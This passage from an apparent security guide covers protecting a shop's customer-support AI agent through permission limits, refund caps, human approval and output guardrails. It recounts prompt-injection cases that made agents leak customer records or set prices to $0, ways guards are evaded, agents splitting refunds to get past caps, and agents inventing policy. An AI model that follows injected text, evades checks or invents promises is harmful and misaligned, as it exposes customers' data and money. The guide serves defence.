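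In another of their scenarios, an organisation checks a procurement agent's permissions only when it first deploys the agent. Over time, other agents come to trust its output, so a compromise does more damage than anyone had assessed. No single event would have prompted a review, so each row also needs a review date. The shop might review T1 and T4 every three months and the others every six.

### Auditing one row

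An assessor can learn a lot from a single row. The assessor should be someone who didn't build the agent, and should choose the row without consulting the team. T1 is a good choice because its low score after the fixes depends on one check in the order tool.

1. The assessor finds the live setting. This means opening the running order tool and locating the rule that takes the account number from the login system. The design document is no substitute.
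2. The assessor tries to break the rule, using two test accounts so that no real customer's data is at stake. In its advice on the OpenClaw agent, IMDA likewise tells deployers to attempt disallowed actions to make sure the restrictions work.
3. The attempt should trigger the alert named in the register. The assessor records who received it, how long it took to arrive and what that person did. One manager should know about the exercise beforehand, but not the person on duty.
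4. The assessor opens the chat as a customer would, preferably on a phone, reads the notice and compares it with the register and with what the agent actually did.

If the order tool refuses the request but no alert arrives, the row has still failed, because the shop would not know that someone was making repeated attempts.

The assessor should then work in the other direction, picking a tool from the live system and looking for its rows in the register. A tool with no row was probably added after the team wrote the document. A general limit with no row may be fine, but someone should be able to explain why the limit exists.

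### How a paper exercise shows itself

Some companies write a threat model only because a customer or regulator wants to see one. The quickest way to spot this is to look at the residual risk column. If every cell is blank or contains "Low", the team probably didn't ask what could still go wrong. Another clue is a row whose owner is "the AI team", which leaves no specific person to contact, or a named person who first hears about the row from the assessor.

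If the threat model was last edited the day before launch and the agent's prompt has changed twelve times since, the document no longer describes the current agent. Wording copied from a catalogue is a weaker sign of a poor threat model, because a careful team may borrow a heading, but it is a serious sign when the row never mentions the company's own tools.

Approvals can turn into a formality too, including the daily approvals of refunds above $50. IMDA recommends tracking how often people reject or change an agent's proposed actions and how long they take to decide. A low rejection rate or very quick decisions may mean that people are approving without reading, or that the agent is usually right. The shop could find out which by adding a few test cases that it knows are wrong and counting how many its staff approve.

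To check the document itself, an assessor can ask the approver what changed because of it. The shop's managing director could answer that transcript emails now contain a link instead of text written by a stranger. An approver who can't name any change probably signed a description of what the team already planned to launch.

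## Limiting what the agent is allowed to do

The shop should fill in the register's permission column before it chooses any output guardrails. Ordinary software enforces permission limits outside the model, so they hold even when someone has manipulated the model. The limits also determine what the guardrails must catch. If the transcript tool can send only to the customer's confirmed address, no guardrail has to check for suspicious addresses.

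Because language models can't reliably separate data from instructions, *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) also concludes that checks outside the model have to decide which tool calls go ahead.

The general principle is least privilege, which means giving each person or program only the access its task requires. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) suggests measuring the result by finding the most consequential thing the agent can complete before someone or something independent has to decide. At the moment, one conversation with the shop's agent could disclose any order in the database, send a stranger's words to any email address, or pay out $50.

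### Filters at both ends and nothing in between

Zenity built its replica of the McKinsey agent in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for making agents without programming. SC Media's *Black Hat* (2025) quotes Zenity's Tamir Ishay Sharbat on why the agent disclosed so much. He said such agents often filter incoming messages and replies separately, but "there's no filter between the LLM and its tools". Anyone who got a message past the filters could use whatever the agent could reach.

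Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* reports that the replica disclosed the names of its tools and data sources, an internal file of account owners, and dozens of complete customer records in one email. No employee had to click anything. Nothing restricted which addresses could start the agent by email or which customers' records the lookup tool could fetch.

Zenity reported the problem on 21 February 2025. Microsoft issued a fix on 24 April and paid an $8,000 bounty. Zenity's tests suggest that the fix is mainly a classifier that recognises text like the reported attack. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection* (2025) is openly wary of security companies' publicity but takes this case seriously because Microsoft did. It warns that attackers can find new wording.

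*Microsoft and Salesforce Patch AI Agent Flaws That Could Leak Sensitive Data* (Security Boulevard, 2026) describes the same kind of leak in one of the flaws that came to light in April 2026. A form connected to Copilot could make Copilot send customer data to an outsider's email address. Limiting who the agent could send data to would have stopped both leaks, however the attacker worded the message.

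Zenity advises companies to list the email addresses that may trigger an agent. This works for an internal mailbox, but the shop's customers can write from any address, so the shop has to limit the agent's tools instead.

### Acting with the customer's rights

An agent can become a confused deputy when the system checks the agent's rights instead of the requester's. In one scenario from the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners, an agent installs software updates. Someone outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its own permissions allow it to.

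In ordinary software, developers can stop a trusted program from being tricked into misusing its privileges by making it check whose request it is carrying out. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argues that no such fix exists for language models, which it calls "inherently confusable". It says developers can only reduce the likelihood of an attack and the damage it does, and that some uses may still be too risky. Computer Weekly's *NCSC warns of confusion over true nature of AI prompt injection* reports the centre's rule that a model should have no more privileges than the people it is dealing with.

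For the shop, this means replacing the service account that can read every order. The login system issues a short-lived pass for the customer's orders instead of just passing on an account number. The order database checks the pass on every call, and the pass is never exposed to the model.

This would be less convenient for guests and people who write by email. A guest with an order number could see the delivery status, but would have to click a link sent to the address on the order before asking for a refund. An emailed question about an order would get a reply with a login link. Some customers would give up and phone instead, and the agent could no longer help someone who asks about their spouse's parcel.

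### Reading less and changing less

Tenable, another security company, built a travel-booking agent in Copilot Studio and gave it records of invented customers. Petri's *Researchers Discover Major Data-Leak Risk in Microsoft Copilot Studio AI Agents* reports that the agent disclosed several customers' records, including card details, and cut the price of a trip to $0. Read-only access to prices would have prevented the price change but not the disclosure of card details.

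The agent's read access therefore needs its own limits. The shop's order tool could return the items, dates and delivery status but leave out the street address, so that the agent can't disclose it. Most customers who ask about a parcel already know their address, but one who wants to check it for a typing mistake would have to open the account page. A thief with the customer's password could open that page too, so this limit protects the address only from leaks through the agent.

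### Checks and caps on refunds

The refund tool needs write access to the payment system, but the model can be limited to proposing refunds. Ordinary code inside the tool then decides whether to pay each one.

| What the code checks | What it prevents |
|---|---|
| The order belongs to the logged-in customer | Refunds on a stranger's order |
| The money goes back to the card that paid | Refunds to another account |
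| Nobody has already refunded the item | A second payment after a lost confirmation |
| Automatic refunds on the order total $50 or less | A $200 claim split into four |
| The courier's record supports a claim of non-delivery | Refunds for parcels that arrived |

The cap has to apply to the whole order because an agent may try another route when a tool refuses a request. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners who use AI assistants, notes that agents do this by design. If the $50 limit applied only to each call, the agent could get around it by splitting a larger amount across several calls.

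Suppose that 150 of the shop's 200 undeserved refunds a day are for parcels reported missing, and 50 are for goods reported broken. The courier check stops the first 150, but the other 50 still cost $2,500 a day, which is over the directors' tolerance of $2,000. If the shop allows each customer one automatic damage refund every six months, and 20 of the 50 claims come from people who have already had one, the loss falls to $1,500 a day.

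This estimate is optimistic, since people who learn that the courier check works may start claiming that their parcels arrived broken. A ceiling of $2,000 a day on all automatic damage refunds would keep those losses within the tolerance whatever customers claim, but it would cover only 40 refunds at the full $50, including those for honest claims. Staff would have to handle the rest. The shop also needs a limit on conversations per visitor, or one person could use up the whole day's allowance.

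Someone has to update these rules when the shop changes couriers or sells a new kind of product. This is a small job with three tools, but Tallam and Miller (2025) warn in *Operationalizing CaMeL* that a company with hundreds of connected systems can end up with duplicated and inconsistent rules that nobody audits centrally.

### Fixed recipients and destinations

An allow-list permits only what is on it. For restricting recipients, it works better than a list of banned addresses, because an attacker can always register a new address.

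The shop can't list all its customers in the agent's settings, but it can limit each conversation to one allowed recipient. The transcript tool would have no address field. It would take the confirmed address from the customer's account and send fixed text with a link that opens after login. This would close the first of the three routes in T4's attack tree, where a visitor types someone else's address into the chat.

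To catch emails with false senders, the mail server can check whether a message came from the domain in its sender address. If the check fails, the shop sends only a fixed acknowledgement, without the sender's words or name. If a guest order contains another person's address, the shop sends that person one fixed message asking them to confirm it, and nothing more until they do. An outsider could still make the shop send a stranger an unwanted message, but could no longer choose its wording.

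The shop also needs a list of allowed network destinations. The agent's server needs to reach only the model provider, the courier and the payment company, so the shop can block everything else. It can also set up the chat page so that browsers load images only from the shop's own servers. It can't control this in customers' mail programs, which is another reason to use fixed text in emails. The main drawback is upkeep, because tracking links will stop working if the courier moves its website and nobody updates the list.

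### How well people approve

Some actions need a person because nobody can undo them or because code can't judge the evidence. The shop's staff already approve refunds above $50, and they would also handle damage claims over the new caps.

People approve more of an agent's actions than they should. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers in four groups, each with a different approval screen, made 960 decisions about an agent's proposed actions. Half of those actions broke the user's instructions.

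| What the reviewer saw | Forbidden actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the next action | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with a statement of the combined effect | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

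The difference between the last two screens could be chance, but most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. A shop's reviewers would see far fewer bad requests than these volunteers did, so they may be less alert. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) found a similar weakness. People in the group that approved actions as they came up accepted 40% of those that went beyond the task.

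Reviewers may also become less careful with practice. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed programmers who review code written by agents, and found that their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points between the first and last tenth of their reviews, even though the code changes weren't getting smaller. Their approval of human-written code fell over the same period. Some of the increase may be trust that the agents had earned. Other users stop reviewing altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents' handling of files, and in 80 of them the user had let the agent act without asking permission, when the alternative was answering hundreds of prompts in a session.

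The shop should therefore keep the number of approvals low. At 33 seconds each, approving 100 refunds a day takes one person 55 minutes. Approving 2,000 would take more than 18 hours, and staff would soon be approving them without checking. The approval screen should show the order, the courier's record and the customer's earlier refunds, all taken directly from the shop's systems, because the agent's summary may repeat whatever the customer told it.

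### Testing the shop against the Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), published on 31 October, is a quick test for a whole design. It concerns three properties:

- [A] The agent can process untrustworthy inputs.
- [B] It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- [C] It can change something or communicate externally.

Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta wants agents to have at most two of these three properties in one session. An agent that needs all three should work under supervision, through human approval or "another reliable means of validation".

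The shop's agent has all three. It can't give up A, because its job is to read what strangers write. Without B it couldn't look up orders, and without C it couldn't pay refunds or send transcripts. Meta's example of a public-facing agent, a travel assistant, keeps A and B but restricts C by having a person confirm every booking or payment and by not letting the assistant visit web addresses it made up.

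The shop can't copy this directly. If the traveller is the one confirming, confirmation protects their money, but the dishonest customer in T2 would gladly confirm a refund. The shop's staff or the code in the refund tool has to validate the refund instead. The shop could argue that its checks are reliable enough to meet the rule for refunds up to $50, but that is a judgement, and the register should record who made it.

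The rule also has a gap that matters for T4. In *New prompt injection papers* (2025), Simon Willison objected that Meta treats the combination of A and C as safe, although an agent that reads untrusted text and can change things may do harm without any private data. For example, an agent with the original transcript tool and no access to orders would satisfy the rule, but an outsider could still use it to send phishing emails from the shop's address.

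Meta presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege and says it doesn't cover an agent's own mistakes, so T3 is outside its scope.

### Separating the plan from the data

CaMeL, a 2025 design from Google DeepMind, tries to keep an agent safe even when it reads hostile text. As Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, a privileged model reads only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted text and returns only the values the program needs, such as a date. Ordinary software then runs the program, tracks where each value came from, and checks a set of rules before every tool call.

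Willison proposed the two-model design in 2023, and the DeepMind researchers later found a flaw in it. Suppose a user asks the agent to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. Hostile text in the notes can't add a step to the plan, but it can replace Bob's address with the attacker's. CaMeL fixes this flaw because its software tracks that the address came from an untrusted source, and can refuse to send the document or ask the user first.

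On AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, messaging, travel and banking tasks, CaMeL reduced successful attacks to nearly zero but lost some usefulness. Tallam and Miller reported a 67% completion rate for it in mid-2025. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) put the loss of usefulness from strict designs of this kind at up to 30%.

CaMeL did worse in later tests. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) has 60 tasks in which the agent has to change its plan as it learns more. CaMeL stopped every attack but completed none of the tasks with any of the four models reported in detail. With no defence, GPT-4o, one of the four, completed 53% of the tasks when not under attack, and 38% of attacks on it succeeded. With DRIFT, a more flexible defence, GPT-4o completed 30% of the tasks, and fewer than 1% of attacks succeeded. *The LLMbda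 Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) found that turning on CaMeL's rule checks halved its usefulness on AgentDojo's banking tasks, and described ways in which secret data could escape CaMeL's tracking.

Kolluri and colleagues think such comparisons are unfair to strict designs, because a company would not let an undefended agent take important actions without approval. They therefore counted approvals as well as completed tasks. Designs that track data in this way completed about as many tasks as an agent that asks before every important action, and needed 1.5 to 2.6 times fewer approvals. This is a considerable advantage, given how people handle approval requests.

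The zero reported in *AgentDyn* is a poor guide to results in the shop, because Li and colleagues built every task to require a change of plan and gave the agents 33 tools on average, whereas a question like "Where is my parcel?" needs one lookup and a reply. Delay may be a bigger obstacle. Tallam and Miller estimate that using two models can take more than ten seconds when there are many items to read, which is too slow for a customer chat.

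CaMeL's main drawback for the shop is that it treats the user as trusted. It would protect the plan from text in a delivery note, but the privileged model follows instructions from whoever is typing, who may be the attacker. The shop has still adopted CaMeL's rule check before each tool call. It can also leave gift messages and delivery notes out of the prompt unless a customer asks about them, which is cheaper than running a second model to read them.

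### The permission column

The shop can now fill in this column for all four threats. The lower MATRA scores it hoped for after the fixes depend largely on these entries.

| Threat | Permission limit | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|
| T1: data leak | The order tool is read-only, accepts only the customer's own pass and leaves out the street address | Someone with a stolen password sees that customer's orders |
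| T2: undeserved refund | Code checks the order, the card, earlier refunds and the courier's record; caps apply per order, per customer and per day; staff approve the rest | A customer lies about a broken item for the first time |
| T3: invented policy | None | The agent can promise anything |
| T4: deceptive email | Emails go only to confirmed addresses, apart from fixed acknowledgements and confirmation requests; no email contains a customer's words | A stranger gets an unwanted but harmless message |

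T2 needs little further work. The code limits what the shop pays even if a customer completely convinces the model, and the directors have already accepted a loss of that size. Guardrails on the agent's wording would add little protection.

The new limits don't reduce T3, because the agent can make a false promise just by replying, without using a tool. They could even make the outcome worse for the customer. If the agent says that an opened kettle qualifies for a refund and the refund tool then correctly blocks the payment, the customer doesn't get the money the shop promised in writing.

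## Choosing and setting output guardrails

Permission limits don't protect against T3, the invented policy, so the shop has to check the agent's replies with an output guardrail before customers read them. An output guardrail can block, edit or escalate a reply or proposed action. For the other three threats, it is mainly a backup in case a permission limit fails.

A guardrail's recall is the share of bad outputs that it catches, and its false positive rate is the share of acceptable outputs that it flags. A stricter setting usually raises both, so the shop can't choose a guardrail by recall alone.

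### Six kinds of check

| Check | What it catches | What it misses | Delay | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern rules | Card numbers, banned phrases | The same meaning in other words | Milliseconds | Almost nothing to run, but staff must maintain the rules |
| Personal data detection | Names, addresses, phone numbers | A "yes" that confirms an address the customer typed | Milliseconds, or longer for names | Low |
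| Trained classifier | Abuse, threats, sexual content | Mistakes about the shop's own rules | Up to a second or two | Moderate |
| Second model with a written policy | Breaches of any rule the shop can write down | Subtle breaches, and text that misleads both models | Often seconds | High |
| Comparison with source documents | Claims that no help page supports | Claims that a wrong help page supports | Often seconds | High, but only for replies about policy |
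| Removal of links and images | Data leaving through web addresses | Data written out in plain words | Milliseconds | Almost nothing, apart from some lost links |

Pattern rules look for fixed words or formats, such as a 16-digit card number. They are predictable, but someone has to think of every wording. A rule against "90 days" doesn't match "three months". *Comparative Framework Analysis for Enterprise Generative AI Applications* (2026) measured one pattern-based guardrail on a small, hand-written set of test cases. The guardrail caught 69% of the violations, and 73% of its blocks were correct. The set included deliberately difficult cases, so neither figure predicts results on ordinary traffic.

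Personal data detectors combine patterns for email addresses and phone numbers with a trained model for names. GovTech Singapore recommends them for chat replies and official emails. But a support agent has good reason to mention the customer's own name and order, so a detector alone would flag thousands of good replies. The shop's code has to compare each detected item with the logged-in customer's record and flag only the items that aren't in it.

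A trained classifier gives each text a score, and the operator sets the threshold above which a text is flagged. Most available classifiers detect general harms such as hate, violence and encouragement of self-harm, but none can check whether a reply gives the shop's correct returns deadline.

A second model, often called a judge, checks the draft reply against a written policy. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend a similar check on new tasks before an agent carries them out. The shop can add a rule to the policy in plain English within minutes. But the judge is a language model too, so text that misleads the agent may also mislead the judge.

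Some judges write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, but this may add little when they are checking replies. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) compared a reasoning guard with a single-pass classifier that Na built. The classifier scored 77.3 on harmful replies, against 76.6 for the reasoning guard, and was about 150 times faster. The reasoning guard was still better at judging users' requests.

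To compare an answer with its source, the agent attaches the help-page passage it relied on to each statement about policy. Ordinary code checks that the passage exists and contains every number in the statement. A second model then judges whether the passage supports the statement. If the agent can't supply a passage, the statement doesn't go out. This addresses the cause of T3 in the register, but it doesn't help when the help page is wrong, and it may miss an exception that the reply leaves out.

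Removing links and images requires no judgement about meaning. In the OpenClaw case, Van hamme and colleagues suggest stripping or rewriting any web address that contains encoded data. But Zenity found ways around Salesforce's link filter, so the shop shouldn't rely on recognising bad links. In a safer design, the agent chooses from a few named destinations, such as "returns page", and ordinary code inserts the link. The chat window shows everything else as plain text and loads no images.

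With five replies in an average conversation, the shop would check 100,000 replies a day. That costs $100 a day at a tenth of a cent per check and $1,000 at one cent, which is two-thirds of the $1,500 that the shop still expects to lose to refund fraud. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) found that the closed frontier models it tested cost 10 to 100 times as much as specialised products for detecting jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules. For companies that host their own models, running a second large model as a guard can raise the computing power needed to serve replies to 2.7 times the original, according to *PGuard* (2026), a paper from Alibaba. Alibaba's alternative reads signals inside the agent's own model and adds about 4%, but a shop that rents its model usually has no access to those signals.

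### Checking before anything takes effect

Many chat agents stream their replies, showing words on the screen while the model is still writing. A check that runs on the finished reply is then too late. The shop can hold back the whole reply until the check is done, or check and release it one sentence at a time.

Na's classifier checks a reply sentence by sentence and stops it at the first harmful sentence. Early detection seems to work well for harmful subjects. Of the unsafe replies that *PGuard* detected, it flagged 86% within the first tenth of the text. The shop can't expect such early detection for T3, because a reply may give the correct returns deadline and then end with an invented promise to pay the postage.

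The shop therefore holds each reply until the checks finish. Its replies are short, so the wait should be tolerable. *Choosing Where and How to Moderate* (Hu, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports that calls to Microsoft's commercial filter took between 1.1 and 2.2 seconds on average, including network time. The shop can run its checks in parallel, so the customer waits only for the slowest one.

Checking the reply cannot undo an action the agent has already taken. If the agent pays a refund and then writes to the customer, a filter on the message runs after the refund has been sent. The refund and email tools therefore have to run their own checks before they act.

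The shop could also filter what customers write. Hu and colleagues at Microsoft and the AI company Goodfire compared these arrangements on 1,250 conversations written by trained annotators and a public set of 5,654 prompts. Filtering only the replies gave customers the most useful, safe answers. Filtering both sides let fewer harmful replies through but blocked more harmless requests, because the model could answer many alarming messages safely. A customer who writes "this kettle nearly killed me" needs an answer, so the shop doesn't block messages for their wording. It does check incoming messages to pass any mention of injury or suicide to a person, and to decline medical and legal questions, as GovTech Singapore suggests.

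### What to do with a flagged reply

Blocking suits outputs that could do serious harm. Editing works when the bad part, such as an unapproved link, is easy to cut out. The system can also have the agent try again or hand the conversation to a person.

Rewriting flagged replies can reduce the number that are blocked. Hu and colleagues had a model rewrite each flagged reply, ran the filter on the new version, and blocked it only if the filter flagged it again. This let through most of the replies that would otherwise have been blocked, and the number of harmful replies shown in the sample stayed the same. Rewriting took 0.5 seconds on average in one set-up and 1.6 seconds in the other, and fewer than one conversation in ten needed it. However, some rewrites on sensitive subjects left out information about where to find support, so a person should handle replies to customers in distress.

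One retry is enough for the shop. Even a good check misses some bad replies, so with unlimited retries the agent would keep producing versions until one passed.

The team also has to decide what happens when the check breaks, which may mean that it times out, crashes or returns something the software can't read. *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) found that four guard models gave unreadable verdicts on between 6.5% and 40% of texts about 33,000 words long. Software that only looks for the word "unsafe" in the verdict would let all of those texts through.

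When a check fails, a system that sends the reply anyway "fails open", and one that holds it back "fails closed". The six agencies recommend that agents stop and escalate to a person when in doubt, but also that the rest of the system keeps working where it can. The shop can do both by preparing a fallback for each check. If the personal data check fails, the customer gets a link to the account page instead of order details, and if the source comparison fails, a link to the relevant help page. Neither fallback needs the model, so an outsider who deliberately overloads a check only makes the agent less helpful.

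### One per cent of 20,000

Suppose 20 of the shop's 20,000 daily conversations are bad. A check with 90% recall catches 18 of them and misses two. If its false positive rate is 1%, it also flags about 200 of the 19,980 good conversations. The shop gets about 218 flags, and only 18 of them, about 8%, are correct.

Precision, the share of flags that are correct, depends heavily on how common bad outputs are. A vendor might test the same check on 1,000 bad conversations and 1,000 good ones. The check would flag 900 bad and 10 good, and the vendor could truthfully advertise 99% precision. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) reports that one detector averaged 95.5% precision on two datasets in which most items were the kind it was meant to detect, but 18% on a third in which only about one item in ten was.

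The next table varies the false positive rate while holding recall at 90%. The last column is based on the assumption that a person spends 33 seconds on each flag, the median time Hossain and colleagues' volunteers took with the best approval screen.

| False positive rate | Good conversations flagged | Share of flags that are right | Daily review time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 20 | 47% | 21 minutes |
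| 1% | 200 | 8% | 2 hours |
| 4% | 800 | 2% | 7.5 hours |
| 10% | 2,000 | 1% | 18.5 hours |

At 1%, automatic blocking would stop about 11 good replies for every bad one. This is worthwhile only if a bad reply does more than 11 times as much harm as wrongly blocking a good one. Blocking is therefore clearly justified for a leaked home address but not for a slightly rude sentence. The harm from wrong blocks is easy to underestimate. *TWGuard* (2026), which describes a guardrail adapted to local language use, reports from field experience that false positives can substantially worsen the service and raise maintenance costs.

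At 1%, staff can review the flagged replies, since two hours a day is a small part of one person's job. But the customer has to wait for the review, and a reviewer who finds nothing wrong with 11 out of 12 flagged replies may stop looking closely. If the shop can undo the harm, staff can review the reply after the customer receives it and send a correction. At 4% or 10%, the shop needs a different check or an automatic response that does little harm when the flag is wrong.

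A second, slower check on flagged replies can reduce false alarms. When Alibaba's guard screened replies to a set of ordinary instructions, it flagged 0.215% of them, and a second model reduced this to 0.056%. The second model checked only flagged replies, so it added little computation. It also couldn't catch anything the first check had missed, so the first check should be the more sensitive one.

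Another way to save staff time is to let the guard decide only when it is confident and send the rest to people. *UniGuard* (2026) tested this with a threshold meant to let the guard decide at least 80% of cases alone. On new benchmarks, a version without special training for reliable confidence scores decided only 34% to 42% of cases alone. A shop with that result would send well over 10,000 conversations a day to its staff.

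Developers usually test guards on single replies, but a conversation contains several, so a guard will wrongly flag a larger share of conversations than of replies. If each of five replies has a 1% chance of a wrong flag, and the chances are independent, about 4.9% of good conversations will get at least one. The shop would then interrupt nearly 1,000 customers a day instead of 200.

### Recent measurements

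Many published figures on guardrails come from companies that sell them. Waibl and colleagues point out that one earlier index came from a vendor whose own products ranked first in most categories. None of the three researchers works for a vendor, and their June 2026 benchmark is the broadest recent comparison, covering 33 systems from 17 developers.

The best systems in the benchmark caught 93% to 96% of harmful requests and replies, with few false positives. Specialised guards did as well as general models such as GPT and Claude, and the typical specialised guard was about five times faster. For jailbreaks, general models had the higher median detection rate on three of four datasets. For prompt injection, the top two systems were dedicated detectors. Specialised products did better than in the benchmark's predecessor, *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* (2025), which found that none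 of five commercial systems was good enough for high-stakes use.

Waibl and colleagues left borderline cases out of the new benchmark, so its harmful requests were unambiguous. Each moderation dataset also contained only 300 harmless examples. A guard that flags none of them could still have an underlying false positive rate of 1%, so a test of this size can't distinguish between the first two rows of the table above.

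False positive rates vary widely on real conversations. Alibaba's researchers ran several guards on harmless replies from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. WildGuard wrongly flagged 1.4%, Alibaba's own Qwen3Guard flagged 1.9% or 3.9% depending on the version, and PolyGuard flagged 10.4%. PolyGuard's rate was only 1.2% on a tamer set of instructions. Alibaba has an interest in these comparisons, but its own guard did worse than WildGuard on the WildChat replies.

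Harmless messages that resemble harmful ones cause the most trouble. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), a model with no added defence refused 8% of 100 such prompts. With a guard model in front of it, 26% went unanswered, as did 35% of a larger set designed to provoke false refusals. Stacking defences causes more false refusals, because each defence has its own false alarms. Of the 100 prompts, 56% were refused by at least one of six other safeguards.

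*Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (Demirkiran and Ernstberger, 2026) tested 19 guards on proposed actions, using 1,220 steps from simulated banking, messaging, travel and office tasks. Five of the guards show the range of results.

| Guard | Unsafe actions caught | Safe actions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 97.7% | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 98.8% | 7.2% |
| TS-Guard, built for this task | 89.2% | 7.1% |
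| GLM 5.2 | 99.7% | 31.3% |
| Nemotron Nano 9B | 54.0% | 17.2% |

GLM 5.2 has the highest recall in the table but would be the worst choice for automatic blocking, because it stops almost a third of legitimate actions.

Demirkiran and Ernstberger then translated only the user's request, leaving the rest unchanged. The two strongest guards hardly changed their verdicts. Some smaller ones missed more attacks, with Nemotron Nano 9B's recall falling by 4.5 percentage points in French and 7.4 in Amharic. Several medium-sized guards blocked more safe actions instead. The effect on a single request could be very large. When a user asked in Turkish rather than English for a hotel in Paris, TS-Guard went from blocking 12% of the steps to 92%, a change that a shop with Turkish customers would miss if it tested only in English.

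Most guards are less reliable at detecting harmful content in long texts. Chen and colleagues hid a harmful passage in neutral text from Wikipedia and tested 15 guard configurations on it. Average recall fell from 76% at about 250 words to 25% at about 33,000. WildGuard's recall had already fallen from 86% to 14% at 4,000 words. Dilution was the main cause, since the guards did much better on equally long texts that were entirely harmful. Checking the text in pieces recovered part of the lost recall.

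A support conversation rarely reaches 4,000 words, but an email thread with quoted replies can. The shop should give its guards only the newest reply and the question it answers. It can't leave out the question, because a reply like "Yes, that's fine" may be a promise, depending on the question.

### Setting thresholds on the shop's own traffic

A threshold that works on one set of texts may fail on another. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) set the threshold of a text-similarity guardrail so that it flagged none of 192 legitimate replies from either of two models. When the request templates and document formats changed, the guardrail flagged 8% of one model's legitimate replies and 36% of the other's. Raising the threshold to that level had also eliminated most of the useful detections. For one model, the guardrail caught only one of 19 real problems, down from 11.

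A guard's score of 0.95 doesn't necessarily mean a 95% chance that the reply is bad. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) found that Qwen3Guard and WildGuard were among the most accurate guards it tested but gave less reliable confidence estimates. The shop should therefore set thresholds by counting how many replies each one flags.

Before launch, the shop can run each check on several thousand good replies written by its human staff. To wrongly flag at most 1% of good replies, it sets the threshold at the score that 1% of them exceed. It then runs the check on known bad replies to see how many the check catches at that threshold. To be reasonably sure that a check wrongly flags fewer than 0.1% of good replies, the shop needs about 3,000 good replies without a single flag. The agent's replies will differ from the staff's, so the shop has to repeat these tests after launch, and again whenever it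 changes the model, the prompt or the help pages.

### Whether filters give false assurance

Critics of guardrails argue that filters block known attacks while attackers write new ones. The main evidence for this comes from studies of attackers who adapt to a defence, which the next section covers. Van hamme and colleagues likewise conclude that limiting an agent's tools reduces risk more than trying to detect injected text.

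Filters can fail even when nobody is trying to defeat them. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) tested 647 harmful requests, each written in an indirect, a direct and a blunt version. The model Gemma answered 12 of the blunt versions and 340 of the indirect ones. When four text guards were each set to a false positive rate of 1%, the worst caught 4% of the indirect requests that Gemma answered and the best caught 55%. All four caught more of the requests that Gemma refused anyway. Combining two guards did no better than the best single guard when the pair was held to the same 1% false positive rate.

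A filter prevents nothing when it blocks a request the model would have refused anyway, though it may still be credited with the refusal. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) separated one guard's refusals from the model's own and found that the guard's share ranged from 0% to 99%, depending on what the evaluation let the guard read. To learn what its filter contributes, a company has to compare results with the filter on and off.

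Defenders reply that most bad outputs don't come from determined attackers, and that a cheap check which stops half of them is worth having. In *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026), OpenAI's moderation service blocked only 46% of harmful medical questions, but it wrongly blocked just 0.1% of harmless ones. The paper recommends it as an extra filter rather than a main defence. At those rates, the shop would catch nine of its 20 bad conversations and wrongly block about 20 other customers. Karne's own results also suggest that training can improve guards. After one guard was trained on all three wordings, its recall on the requests that the model answered rose from 24% to 89%.

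Karne's guards read requests, but checking the reply may work better because an indirect question can still get an explicit answer. A larger problem for the shop is that the benchmarks in this research cover hate speech, weapons, hijacked tools and similar dangers, and don't measure how well a guard spots an invented returns policy. The shop can use the research's calculations, but it has to measure its own guard's recall for T3.

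The dispute is easier to settle one threat at a time, because only some of the threats to the shop involve an attacker who can adapt.

### Guardrails for the four threats

For T1, the evidence supports using a filter to catch accidental leaks. If a saved summary from one customer's conversation ends up in another's, the phone number in it will be undisguised, so a simple comparison with the customer's record will find it. A determined attacker could get past the filter by having the agent spell out the number in words or confirm a guess, so the order tool's permission limit has to stop that attacker. A match with someone else's data is rare and serious, so the shop blocks the reply and a person examines every case.

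A filter on wording is nearly useless for T2, because a false claim about a broken vase reads just like a true one. GovTech Singapore suggests applying fraud detection to the agent's own decisions, which uses claim histories and amounts rather than wording. False positives are also less of a problem here. Suppose that 30 of 150 damage claims a day are false, and that a fraud score catches 60% of them with a 5% false positive rate. It flags 18 false claims and six honest ones, so three-quarters of its flags are right. That is accurate enough to justify sending flagged claims to staff, but not refusing them automatically, because six honest customers a day would lose their refunds.

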